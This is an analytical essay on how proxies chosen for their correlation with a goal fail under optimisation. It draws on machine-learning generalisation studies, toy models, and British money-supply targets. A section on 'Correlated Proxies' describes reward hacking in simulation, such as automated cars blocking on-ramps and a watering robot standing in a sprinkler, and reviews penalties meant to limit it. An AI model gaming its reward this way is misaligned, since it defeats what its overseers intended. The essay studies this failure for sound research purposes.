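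A good record within the range can also imply a worse one beyond it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks predicted cancer very well because they recorded an expert's judgement, but they would be absent if the program had to make the diagnosis itself. Similarly, the number of pupils whom teachers enter for an advanced exam may track learning closely because teachers know their pupils, but it may stop doing so once the authority rewards schools for entering more.

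### Two routes to extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal failure can occur. In model insufficiency, the true relation between proxy and goal is the same inside and outside the range, but people have learned too simple a version of it. They may have had too few observations or preferred a simpler measure. For example, a machine-learning system may leave out the higher-order terms of a curve because those terms are small in the observed region. Missing the bend concealed by a correlation of 0.704 is a failure of this type.

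In a change of regime, the relation changes beyond some point, so even someone who knows it perfectly within the range will go wrong past that point. One of their examples is an instrument that underestimates wind speed once the wind exceeds what the instrument was designed for. In their simple model, the goal equals M + x when the metric M is at most a, and M + y when M is higher. If x and y are constants, the goal still rises one for one with the metric on both sides of a. The only loss is a single drop at a, which raising the metric further can eventually make up for. A change of slope is more serious, because if the slope beyond a is negative, the goal keeps falling with every further SD of the metric.

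With model insufficiency, the observed range contains evidence about what happens outside it, which the authority can look for in the shape of the relation. But if the regime changes beyond that range, the authority would need to know something about the mechanism or measure learning in a few schools outside the old range.

The shape of the observed relationship is a useful guide only a short distance beyond the data. Models fitted to the same data tend to agree near it and diverge far from it. If the authority fits a curve with a squared term to 30 schools, the standard error of its prediction for average learning is about 0.5 SD at a score of 2 and about 4 SD at a score of 6. Many curves that fit the record almost equally well therefore imply very different results from pushing scores that high.

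Shrinkage, the correction for the optimizer's curse, reduces the apparent advantage of distant options most, because they are the most uncertain. It therefore often favours staying close to the data.

### Equal records and different behaviour

Machine learning offers many measurements of something close to carry-over. Developers can train hundreds of models for one task, then measure each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data and on examples from a new source. Each model corresponds to a candidate measure, and the correlation between the two accuracies across models shows how well performance within the range predicts performance beyond it. The analogy is imperfect because accuracy is not a slope and nobody reached the new data by optimising a model's output.

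D'Amour and colleagues argued in 2020 that a model's performance within the range of its training data often doesn't determine its performance outside that range. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can still behave very differently elsewhere, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random starting point of training).

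Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate of transmission β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the data. Infections grow by about 10% a day if β = 0.6 and D = 2, and also if β = 0.15 and D = 20, but about 1.5% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. Even though the form of the model is exactly right, accurate early data are not enough to tell which forecast is correct.

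An example with real data comes close to the authority's problem. Geneticists predict traits from many genetic variants, some so highly correlated that they are nearly interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives from each group of correlated variants. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but the rank correlation between the predictors' performance on this group and on "non-British" participants was only 0.135. If carry-over were that low in the school example and outside slopes averaged zero, it would raise expected learning at 6 from 1.02 to only about 1.16.

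They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in random seed. Like fitted curves, the copies differed more on images unlike their training data. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with an SD of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. In a set of 113 categories, pairs of copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of images showing the same categories in unusual settings.

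Underspecification differs from the failure with ink marks. If the best predictor within the range has to rely on the marks, every well-trained model will tend to fail in the same way once they disappear. In an underspecified problem, some of the models with equally good records within the range would also work in the new setting, but those records give no way to tell which.

### Accuracy on the line

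*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a large study published the following year, seemed to point the other way. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. After they rescaled both accuracies, the relationship between them was usually close to a straight line. Among 1,060 models trained on one set of small photographs, accuracy on the familiar data explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set. For satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation in worst-region accuracy on images from later years. Accuracy often dropped on the unfamiliar data, but the models that did better on familiar data generally did better there too.

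In these results, carry-over appears to be close to 1. They are compatible with much of what D'Amour and colleagues found, because Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal records. Range restriction lowers carry-over as it does any correlation. If the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation of 0.99 drops to about 0.14 when the spread of inside accuracy shrinks to a fiftieth of its original size.

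A record can therefore be very useful for discarding weak candidates but almost useless for choosing among the best ones. At high scores, a measure with a true correlation of 0.5 may well be a better choice for the authority than one with 0.1, but the authority has much less reason to prefer 0.51 to 0.49.

Range restriction does not explain all the exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to photographs also made performance harder to predict, with accuracy on the original photographs explaining only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. It explained 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs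 themselves. Whether accuracy carries over can therefore depend on a detail of the new conditions that few people would think to check.

### When better records predict worse results

Later research looked for conditions in which the correlation between accuracy inside and outside the range breaks down or reverses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make it negative.

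Another objection is that accuracy may carry over well on the usual benchmarks partly because of the kinds of new data researchers happened to collect. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks leave out the changes in data that would hurt a model relying on spurious correlations (associations that hold in the training data but not reliably elsewhere). It derives conditions under which a change exposes such reliance, and shows that accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data, should then disappear. It does not establish how often users meet such changes.

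Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that better accuracy inside the range can go with worse accuracy on many cases outside it, even when the overall correlation is high. They trained 1,800 models to recognise abnormal chest X-rays in four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all the images in the fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the first four. An algorithm then searched the fifth collection for images on which the correlation was negative, and found a group of 55,000, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Both figures can hold because accuracy on the remaining images varied far more between models and so largely determined the overall correlation.

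The researchers checked the result on models that the search had not used. Randomly chosen groups of images kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Groups with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.

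MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. A hospital still has reason to prefer a model with a good record, since the models that did better at the first hospital also did better on average elsewhere. But a good average can hide losses for most of the people concerned. A school authority that cares about the weakest pupils would need to check separately whether a good record carries over for them.

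The candidates matter as well as the new data. Vision-language models not specifically trained on the X-ray collections showed a correlation of 0.94 on the images from the search. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of robustness, because such models may have seen the public datasets in training, or both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Still, the reversal evidently depends on how the models were produced as well as on the images.

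Further studies suggest that no single figure describes how well performance within the range carries over beyond it. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), accuracy within the range was the best predictor of performance on corrupted versions of familiar images, but a weak and inconsistent predictor when the classes of object changed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared how well image classifiers recognised inputs unlike anything in their training data. This ability improved with accuracy within the range up to a point and then declined, but a single correlation across all the models hid this pattern. Where the relationship has this shape, choosing the candidate with the best record can be worse than choosing one with a merely good record.

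Testing a candidate proxy in one new setting may not show whether it will work in others, either. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, measured language models on several unfamiliar test sets during training and removed the part of performance that could be explained by results on familiar data. Whether the remaining performance on two test sets moved together or in opposite directions depended strongly on the model, and no general pattern emerged. If this held for school measures, a test that stayed reliable under pressure to raise scores in rural schools would not necessarily do so in city schools.

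### Changes aimed at the adopted measure

The theory behind accuracy on the line gives another reason for caution. Miller and colleagues analysed simple classifiers of high-dimensional data and assumed that the new data differed from the old partly by a shift in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any classifier trained without knowledge of the shift. The shift therefore affects all the classifiers in much the same way, and their rescaled accuracies stay close to a line.

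The result can fail if someone chooses the direction after seeing the classifiers. In this model with d dimensions, the worst direction for a given classifier moves it about √d times as far off the line as a typical random direction does. Miller and colleagues used 100,000 dimensions in a simulation, which makes the factor about 300.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simple kind of neural network. Two networks with different random features had the same error on familiar data. A small shift in the data, designed to make one network fail, roughly tripled that network's error but barely changed the other's.

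Optimising a proxy resembles the designed shift more than the random one. An authority that keeps every change that raises scores will also keep those that don't improve learning, so it moves its schools towards whatever the adopted test overrates, even if nobody intends to exploit the test. Developers who optimise a model's output against a reward model do something similar. Estimates of carry-over based on new hospitals or new photographs are therefore probably too high for a strongly optimised proxy, though these studies don't show by how much.

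The authority could also keep recording some of the 19 rejected measures without rewarding schools for the results, since a change that exploits a flaw in the adopted test may leave them unaffected. If the adopted score rises and the others do not, the authority has a warning before it can measure learning ten years later. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) develops a related idea for machine learning, using agreement between models to estimate their accuracy on new data. This approach can fail when the models share a weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting outside performance failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations between categories and other attributes. Likewise, if drilling old exam papers raises both reading and mathematics scores, the two can rise together while pupils learn less.

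## Toy models in which the proxy is chosen or learned from data

A few toy models derive the proxy from data on the goal instead of taking it as fixed. None covers the whole process, from listing candidate proxies to optimizing the chosen one beyond the observed range. But each includes a factor that affects how well the chosen proxy keeps tracking the goal, such as the size of the sample used to choose it or the behaviour over which the two were correlated.

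### A proxy fitted to 50 points

In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether the method used to reach a high proxy score affects how good the outcome is. One method is to draw random outcomes until one scores well, and another is to take a single outcome and improve its score step by step. Garrabrant suggested comparing outcomes with the same score from the two methods, and two researchers wrote a program to do this.

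Their goal was a small neural network with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1. They trained it on random data, which made its output vary irregularly from place to place. The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained to match the goal at 50 random points. They then took a million random points and moved each one 50 small steps in the direction that raised the proxy fastest. They grouped the original and moved points into narrow bands of proxy score and compared the two groups' average goal values within each band. They repeated this for ten pairs of networks.

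At the same proxy score, the climbed points were fairly consistently worse on the goal than the random points, probably because 50 points give very little information about a function of ten inputs. Cutting each input's range in half divides the space into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so at least 95% of the cells contained none of the 50 points. Climbing follows the proxy's slope, which in those cells had little to do with the goal's slope.

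As a check, the researchers also drew random points 100 at a time and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Within each band, these points did as well on the goal as other random points, because a choice that depends only on the proxy score cannot change how well points with that score tend to do on the goal. An authority that picks the highest-scoring of 100 existing schools therefore gets the kind of school found at that score in its records, while one that climbs may not.

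The result reversed when the researchers trained the proxy to match the goal's slopes rather than its values at the 50 points. Climbed points then did better on the goal than random points with the same proxy score. To see how this can happen, suppose that proxy and goal both average 0.5, and that random points with a proxy score of 0.8 average only 0.65 on the goal because part of their high score is error. A point that climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 on the proxy along accurate slopes also gains about 0.3 on the goal and ends near 0.8. If the slopes are poor and it gains only 0.1 on the goal, it ends at 0.6, below the random points.

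Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since a slope in ten dimensions has ten numbers and a value has one. Still, the reversal suggests that data on how schools differ are the wrong kind of evidence for an authority that intends to change its schools. The authority would need to know how learning responds when a particular school changes something, which it could find out only by experiment.

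The researchers trained one proxy for each goal, so the model has no rejected candidates. They also drew their 50 points from the whole range of inputs, whereas the authority's record stops at 2 SD.

### A proxy reconstructed from a ranking

In a later model, a program infers what a person wants from their ranking of examples. The person cares about five quantities, each between −1 and 1. Their true utility (a number for how good a state is) is a random polynomial in these quantities with 4⁵ = 1,024 coefficients. The person ranks 20 random states but misjudges the utility of each by a random error with a standard deviation a little over half the typical spread of utility between states. The program then finds the polynomial with the smallest coefficients that reproduces the ranking, and uses it as the proxy.

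Twenty states can be ranked in about 2⁶¹ different orders, so the ranking gives at most about 61 bits of information about the 1,024 coefficients. Many very different polynomials would produce the same ranking.

The researchers ran the model 100 times. Each time they generated 1,000 new states and looked up the true rank of the state with the highest proxy score. It was among the best 100 in about a quarter of the runs, compared with the 10% expected from a random pick. But it was also among the worst 200 in about a quarter of the runs, compared with 20% for a random pick. With 100 runs, the difference between 25% and 20% could easily be chance, but choosing by the proxy did not visibly reduce the risk of picking a very bad state.

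Every proxy in these runs reproduced all the comparisons the person had reported, but some led to excellent choices and others to terrible ones.

The same researchers built another model without a learning step, in which a buyer divides a budget among several goods using wrong estimates of their value. When the estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.7, the budget ranked highest by the estimates was also the best on average. When they were typically off by a factor of 20, true utility rose with estimated rank up to about the 950th of 1,000 budgets, then dropped sharply. The modeller sets the size of the error in this model, and so decides whether strong optimisation does harm, whereas in the ranking model the error depends on how many examples the person ranked and how carefully.

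### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, include the observed range in the definition of a proxy. They argue that people choose a proxy because it seems to capture the goal for some familiar distribution of behaviour. Their model represents that behaviour by a base policy, from which optimisation starts. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For situations and actions that the base policy never produces, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

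Laidlaw and colleagues also use the base policy to define reward hacking, which they say occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the goal is to keep everyone's journey short. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. Under strong optimisation, the automated cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

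A correlation alone doesn't prevent this, but a correlation together with a limit on how far behaviour changes can. The argument is short enough to give in full for schools. Let p be the share of schools of a certain kind in the old system, and q their share in the new one. The chi-squared divergence adds up the changes over all kinds of school:

χ² = sum of (q − p)²/p

Dividing by p makes the sum large when rare kinds become common. A kind of school that grows from 30% to 40% of the total contributes 0.03 to the sum, while one that grows from 0.1% to 10% contributes 9.8.

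Measure score U and learning V in SDs from their averages in the old system, where their correlation is r.

1. Let D = U − rV. In the old system D averages zero, and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
2. In the new system the average of D is the sum of qD. Since the sum of pD is zero, this equals the sum of (q − p)D.
3. Write each term of that sum as √p × D multiplied by (q − p)/√p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' sum of squares times the square root of the second factors' sum of squares. The average of D is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
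4. Because D = U − rV, rearranging gives

average V ≥ (average U − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

The right-hand side is a guaranteed minimum for learning in the new system, relative to the old. It rises with the average score and falls as the mix of schools moves away from the old mix. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose optimising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

The size of the guarantee depends on r, and the winner's curse inflates the observed r. When the authority chose among 20 differing measures using 30 schools, the chosen measure had an observed correlation of 0.67 but a true correlation of 0.51. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the authority shifts the whole curve upwards by m SDs. Then χ² = e^(m²) − 1, and the bound gives the following results.

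| Rise in average score | Guaranteed change in learning with r = 0.67 | Guaranteed change in learning with r = 0.51 | Regression forecast with r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| 1 SD | +0.04 | −0.25 | +0.51 |
| 2 SD | −5.1 | −8.4 | +1.02 |

With the inflated correlation, the authority would believe it could raise scores by up to 1.05 SD without any risk to learning, but the true guarantee ends at 0.76 SD. At a rise of 6 SD, the bound is useless with either correlation, since even with 0.67 it allows learning to fall by more than 70 million SD.

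By the same inequality, the average score can rise by at most √χ², so the guaranteed gain in learning is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That factor is 0.38 for a correlation of 0.67 and 0.27 for 0.51, so the inflated correlation overstates the largest possible guarantee by about 40%, however the authority changes its schools.

That limit on the score closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty, as long as the reward has finite variance under the base policy. Suppose a language model gives a certain high-scoring output once in a billion times, and optimisation raises that to once in 200. The KL distance is only about 0.07, but χ² is about 25,000.

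Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case. Learning can be split into a part that follows the score, rU, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A change in the mix of schools that matches the scores perfectly doesn't affect the average remainder, so only the rest of the change can do damage. The guarantee becomes

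average V ≥ r × average U − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (average U)²)

If each kind of school becomes more or less common in exact proportion to its score, the last term is zero and the guarantee equals the regression forecast. For the shifted bell curve, the improvement is small. With r = 0.51 and a rise of 1 SD, the worst-case loss is 0.22 instead of 0.25, and the guarantee still ends at 0.76 SD.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

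| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty made it do better. However, these figures come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can tune the penalty that way when the true reward is unknown.

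Liu and colleagues also show that results can depend heavily on the assumed correlation, r. In the tomato environment, a robot waters plants, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The starting policy earns a true reward of about 6. Their method raised this to 7.4 when they assumed r = 0.5, but lowered it to 0.2 when they assumed r = 0.7. The winner's curse inflates the correlation in the school example by close to the same 0.2. But a lower assumed r isn't always better. Assuming r = 0.1 was just as bad as 0.7 for the tomatoes, and in the insulin simulator 0.7 did much better than 0.5.

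Neither method comes with a principled way to find r. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample, using Fisher's transformation to get a confidence interval, and taking its lower end as a cautious estimate. This works for a proxy the designer chose in advance, since the true correlation then falls below a 95% interval only one time in 40. But if the proxy is the measure with the highest observed correlation among 20 differing measures in 30 schools, the true correlation falls below the interval about one time in five.

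The guarantee also requires that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one proxy and one correlation, with no rejected candidates. Their model therefore shows only that the proxy could be arbitrarily bad beyond the base policy's range, not how it is likely to behave there.

### A model with all the steps

One can add the missing parts using the quantities already introduced for the school authority. The numbers are illustrative, and the steps would be the same with different ones.

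1. Draw 20 measures. Give each an inside slope, typically about 0.30, and an outside slope that averages zero with an SD of 0.2. Let the carry-over between the two be 0.5.
2. Draw 30 schools from the observed range and compute each measure's correlation with learning.
3. Adopt the measure with the highest correlation.
4. Push that measure to a score of 6, applying the inside slope up to 2 and the outside slope beyond it.
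5. Compare learning at 6 with the forecast from the regression line, then repeat everything with new measures and new schools.

The adopted measure has an average observed correlation of 0.67, so at a score of 6 the regression line forecasts 0.67 × 6, or about 4.0 SD of learning. Using the true correlation of 0.51 lowers the forecast to 3.1 SD. Applying an outside slope of 0.13 beyond a score of 2 lowers it further to 1.5 SD, the figure already calculated for this carry-over.

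The total shortfall is therefore about 2.5 SD, of which the winner's curse accounts for roughly 1 SD and leaving the observed range for the other 1.5. These shares depend on the order of the corrections. If the authority first replaced the slope beyond 2 with the correct one, the forecast would drop from 4.0 to about 1.9, and correcting the correlation would then remove only another 0.3. Most of the winner's curse error arises because the overestimated correlation is extrapolated beyond 2, where the slope was wrong anyway.

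Up to a score of 2, the winner's curse is the only reason the authority gets less learning than it expects (1.0 SD instead of 1.3). Over the next 4 SD of score, it expects another 2.7 SD of learning and gets 0.5.

### What changes with the selection step

A fixed-proxy model that assumes a correlation of 0.67 and a linear relationship would overstate the early gain by about a third. Starting with 0.51 instead would fix that. But the size of this correction depends on the number of candidate proxies, how much they differ and the number of schools, none of which are in a fixed-proxy model.

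It would also give no reason for the breakdown to start in one place instead of another. A straight line never breaks down, and a modeller who adds a bend can put it anywhere. Selection makes some places much more likely. Suppose that learning rises by 1 for each SD of score up to some point and stays flat after it, with noise that has an SD of 1. The correlation across all schools depends on where the rise stops:

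| Score at which learning stops rising | Correlation with learning |
|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.698 |
| 3 | 0.707 |
| Never | 0.707 |

A measure that stops working at the average score will usually not be chosen. One that stops working at a score of 2 has almost the same correlation as one that works everywhere, so it is nearly as likely to be chosen. Choosing by correlation therefore removes measures that fail among ordinary schools but keeps many that fail at scores few schools have. The adopted proxy will tend to work well at first and break down near or beyond the edge of the data.

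The third difference is that proxies with equally good records can lead to different results. Suppose many authorities each adopt a measure with an observed correlation of 0.67 in 30 schools, and each pushes it to 6. Learning then averages about 1.5 SD but varies between authorities with an SD of about 0.8, so results of 0.7 and 2.4 would both be unsurprising. A fixed-proxy model with one correlation and one curve gives every authority the same average result. The ranking model is a more extreme case of this variation, since all its proxies had perfect records.

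### Whether people choose proxies by correlation

David Manheim simulated networks of causes, similar to Wentworth's nail factory, and picked proxies from them either at random or for their high correlation with the goal. He concluded that neither approach was particularly useful, because people don't pick metrics this way. In his view, people have some understanding of what causes what, and they go wrong when they reason badly about causes or overlook ways others can interfere with the metric. He also tried fitting proxies to random polynomials and could draw no clear lesson from the results, though he admitted that he might have stopped too early.

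Manheim was looking for specific forms of failure. Selection by correlation probably doesn't add any to the four he had described with Garrabrant, but it does affect how much the forecast overstates the gain and where failure is likely to begin. His objection is still a good one for committees that design a metric by discussion. It applies less to companies that rank dozens of metrics by their statistical record, as Zalando did with 69, or to developers who train a reward model on human judgements.

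A model can also include causal judgement alongside correlation. Suppose the authority's experts rate the 20 measures by how well they expect them to hold up under pressure, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the outside slopes and none with the inside slopes. The authority drops the ten measures with the lowest ratings, then adopts the one with the highest correlation among the rest. Choosing from ten measures instead of 20 lowers the chosen measure's observed correlation from 0.67 to about 0.62 and its true correlation from 0.51 to 0.48. But learning at a score of 6 rises from about 1.5 to 1.7 SD, because the remaining measures have better outside slopes. In this model, fairly weak judgement about causes therefore helps more at high scores than a slightly higher observed correlation.

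Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that designers picture a range of typical behaviour and write a reward that captures the goal within it. Such designers reason about causes, but only for the situations they have in mind. Outside that range, their proxy can fail just as one chosen by correlation can.

### One proxy, one joint distribution

Another objection is that a proxy's history can't matter once someone has adopted it. The proxy and the goal have a single joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of their values. A fixed-proxy model can use any joint distribution, including ones in which the error depends on the goal, as Majka and El-Mhamdi show. If the modeller picks the right one, information about the 19 rejected measures couldn't improve the prediction.

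For a single, well-understood proxy, this is correct, and the simpler model is better. An engineer who knows the wind speed at which an instrument starts to fail doesn't need to know why the company bought it. But the modeller usually knows only the record, which is compatible with many joint distributions. A model of selection assigns these distributions different probabilities. In the school example, it gives the outside slope of 0.13, which the modeller could then put into a fixed-proxy model.

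Even that model would understate the risk. Its slope of 0.13 beyond the range is an average over the measures that the authority might have adopted. For about a quarter of those measures, pushing the score past 2 reduces learning. Because the average slope is positive, the model would show no harm from any amount of optimisation.

The joint distribution may also change during optimisation. Selecting by a threshold, as Majka and El-Mhamdi do, doesn't change the relation between proxy and goal at each score, but climbing may. In the experiment with 50 points, the goal and proxy functions stayed the same, but among points with equal scores, the average value of the goal depended on whether the researchers had drawn the points at random or climbed to them. A fixed-proxy model of climbing therefore needs a second joint distribution, which the old records don't supply.

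### Whether enough data would solve the problem

The winner's curse shrinks as the record grows, but the full model only partly supports the inference that the selection step matters just for small samples.

| Schools in the record | Forecast of learning at 6 | Forecast with the true correlation | Actual learning at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

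With 300 schools, the winner's curse is almost gone, and some of the advantage of choosing a better proxy carries over to high scores. But the loss from leaving the observed range stays at about 1.6 SD no matter how many schools the authority adds.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a choice inside the observed range delivers none of its predicted benefit, even with unlimited data. A decision maker can set a dose anywhere between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to its maximum at a dose of, say, 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. The decision maker has unlimited data on doses spread evenly over the whole range, and fits a straight line through the origin. The fitted line slopes upward, so the decision maker chooses a dose of 1, which has no benefit. The paper uses "winner's curse" broadly,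 for any tendency of an optimised choice to fall short of its estimate.

The correlation between dose and benefit is 0.98, and the line fits closely almost everywhere. Because the line slopes upwards, the predicted benefit is highest at a dose of 1. The predicted benefit there is 99.5% of the maximum, but the actual benefit is zero. Using separate samples to choose and check the line doesn't help, because every sample gives the same line.

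Anyone who measured the benefit at a dose of 1 would notice the problem at once. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that problems with many variables give more opportunities for such errors. A model can fit very well on average and still be badly wrong for rare combinations of variables, and optimisation tends to select the combinations where the model's prediction is too favourable.

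In their second example, the model has the correct form. An agency places refugees in town A or town B, and each person's chance of success depends on one personal trait and not on the town. Almost everyone in the records went to B, so the data hardly show whether the trait would matter as much in A. The agency uses ridge regression, which favours small coefficients and so attributes half of the trait's effect to the trait itself and half to having the trait in town B. The fitted model wrongly implies that people with low values of the trait would do better in A. If each standard deviation of the trait is worth b, the agency expects to gain about 0.2b per person from moving them but gains nothing.

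This error would eventually disappear if the agency kept sending the same small share of people to A and collecting data. In the version that Bastani and colleagues analyse, the share in A shrinks as the data set grows. The model's average prediction error then goes to zero, but the imaginary gain remains.

They also simulated a realistic version with 43 locations, in which no assignment of refugees could raise expected employment. The standard methods still reported gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published work on real refugees. This doesn't show that the published gains are false. After seeing the critique, the researchers behind one of those results produced new estimates that support real gains and don't rely on a model's predictions.

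Data from beyond the old range are far more useful to the school authority than additional data from within it. Even with unlimited records up to a score of 2, its uncertainty about the adopted measure's slope outside that range has a standard deviation of 0.17. Raising ten schools to a score of 4 by the method it intends to use everywhere, and measuring learning in them, would reduce this to about 0.11, but the authority would have to wait ten years for that measurement.

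## Proxies chosen from data in monetary policy, medicine and finance

In a simulation, the modeller knows every slope and can work out how much of a shortfall came from the winner's curse and how much from leaving the observed range. Nobody knows this much about a real proxy, but in a few cases a comparison helps to separate the causes. A second measure chosen from the same data may have held up better, or time may have passed between the end of the data and the first use of the proxy.

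### Money in Britain

Inflation responds slowly to policy, so in the early 1970s many central banks began to steer the money supply as an intermediate step. They could measure it in several ways. In Britain, M1 was mainly cash and current accounts. M3 also included time deposits, which earn interest, and certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for large deposits.

The statistical case for using the money supply as a guide to policy looked fairly good. In 1970 Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, economists at the Bank of England, wrote in *The importance of money* that money and incomes had grown at about the same rate over the previous fifty years or so. They attributed part of this correlation to the Bank's own behaviour, because it had usually tried to limit swings in interest rates. When incomes rose and people sold securities to raise cash, the Bank bought some of them,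 which increased the money supply. Goodhart and Crockett warned that the correlation might not survive if the authorities chose to "alter the rules of the game". Two years later their colleague Lionel Price concluded more confidently that equations for the demand for money were accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy.

In 1974 Hacche, another Bank economist, tested such equations on new data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. For each definition of money, Hacche fitted several equations to 32 quarters of data, from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. The equations predicted the growth of money from real income, prices and interest rates. Hacche kept the equation for each definition that did best by the usual statistical criteria, then used it to forecast the next ten quarters one at a time.

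| | M1 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained in the original data | 49% | 56% |
| Typical error in the original data | 1.35% | 0.95% |
| Later quarters with an error over twice the typical one | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Growth of the aggregate, third quarter of 1971 to first quarter of 1974 | 20% | 75% |

M3's equation fitted better than M1's, so anyone choosing between them by fit would have picked M3. If M3's equation had stayed valid, its error should have exceeded twice the typical size in about one quarter in 20. M1's test was easier to pass because its typical error was larger, but the difference in growth leaves little doubt that it was M3's relation that had changed.

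In September 1971 the Bank had introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. It removed the ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. They began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit in their own names. The value of certificates held outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million by the end of 1972. At times companies could profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money, which raised M3 without any change in their real business.

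The winner's curse probably explains some of the deterioration. But Hacche selected the M1 equation in the same way from the same quarters, and its forecasts mostly remained accurate. Overfitting should also produce errors in both directions, whereas the M3 equation underpredicted growth in nine of the ten quarters. The reform explains the pattern better. M1, which excluded time deposits, was the easiest to forecast, while total M3 and companies' holdings of M3, where large deposits mattered most, were the hardest.

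The economists Artis and Lewis thought that the demand for money had not shifted and that people were holding more money than they wanted. Hacche replied that such an excess should have appeared in M1 too, and that companies with unwanted money were unlikely to have borrowed so heavily. On either account, more data from before 1971 would not have helped, because the big banks had not competed freely for deposits in any of those quarters. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the move to free competition was a change of regime.

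The winner's curse may have played a larger part in the attempt to repair the equations. Hacche refitted them with data up to the end of 1972 and added the interest rate on certificates of deposit. There were four main ways to construct this variable, and Hacche chose one partly for how well it forecast the following five quarters. The new M3 equation made only one significant error in those quarters, but this was not an independent test, because Hacche had already used them to choose the variable. Hacche still advised caution in using the equation, because it relied on only five quarters of experience with the new system.

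### Goodhart's remark and the British targets

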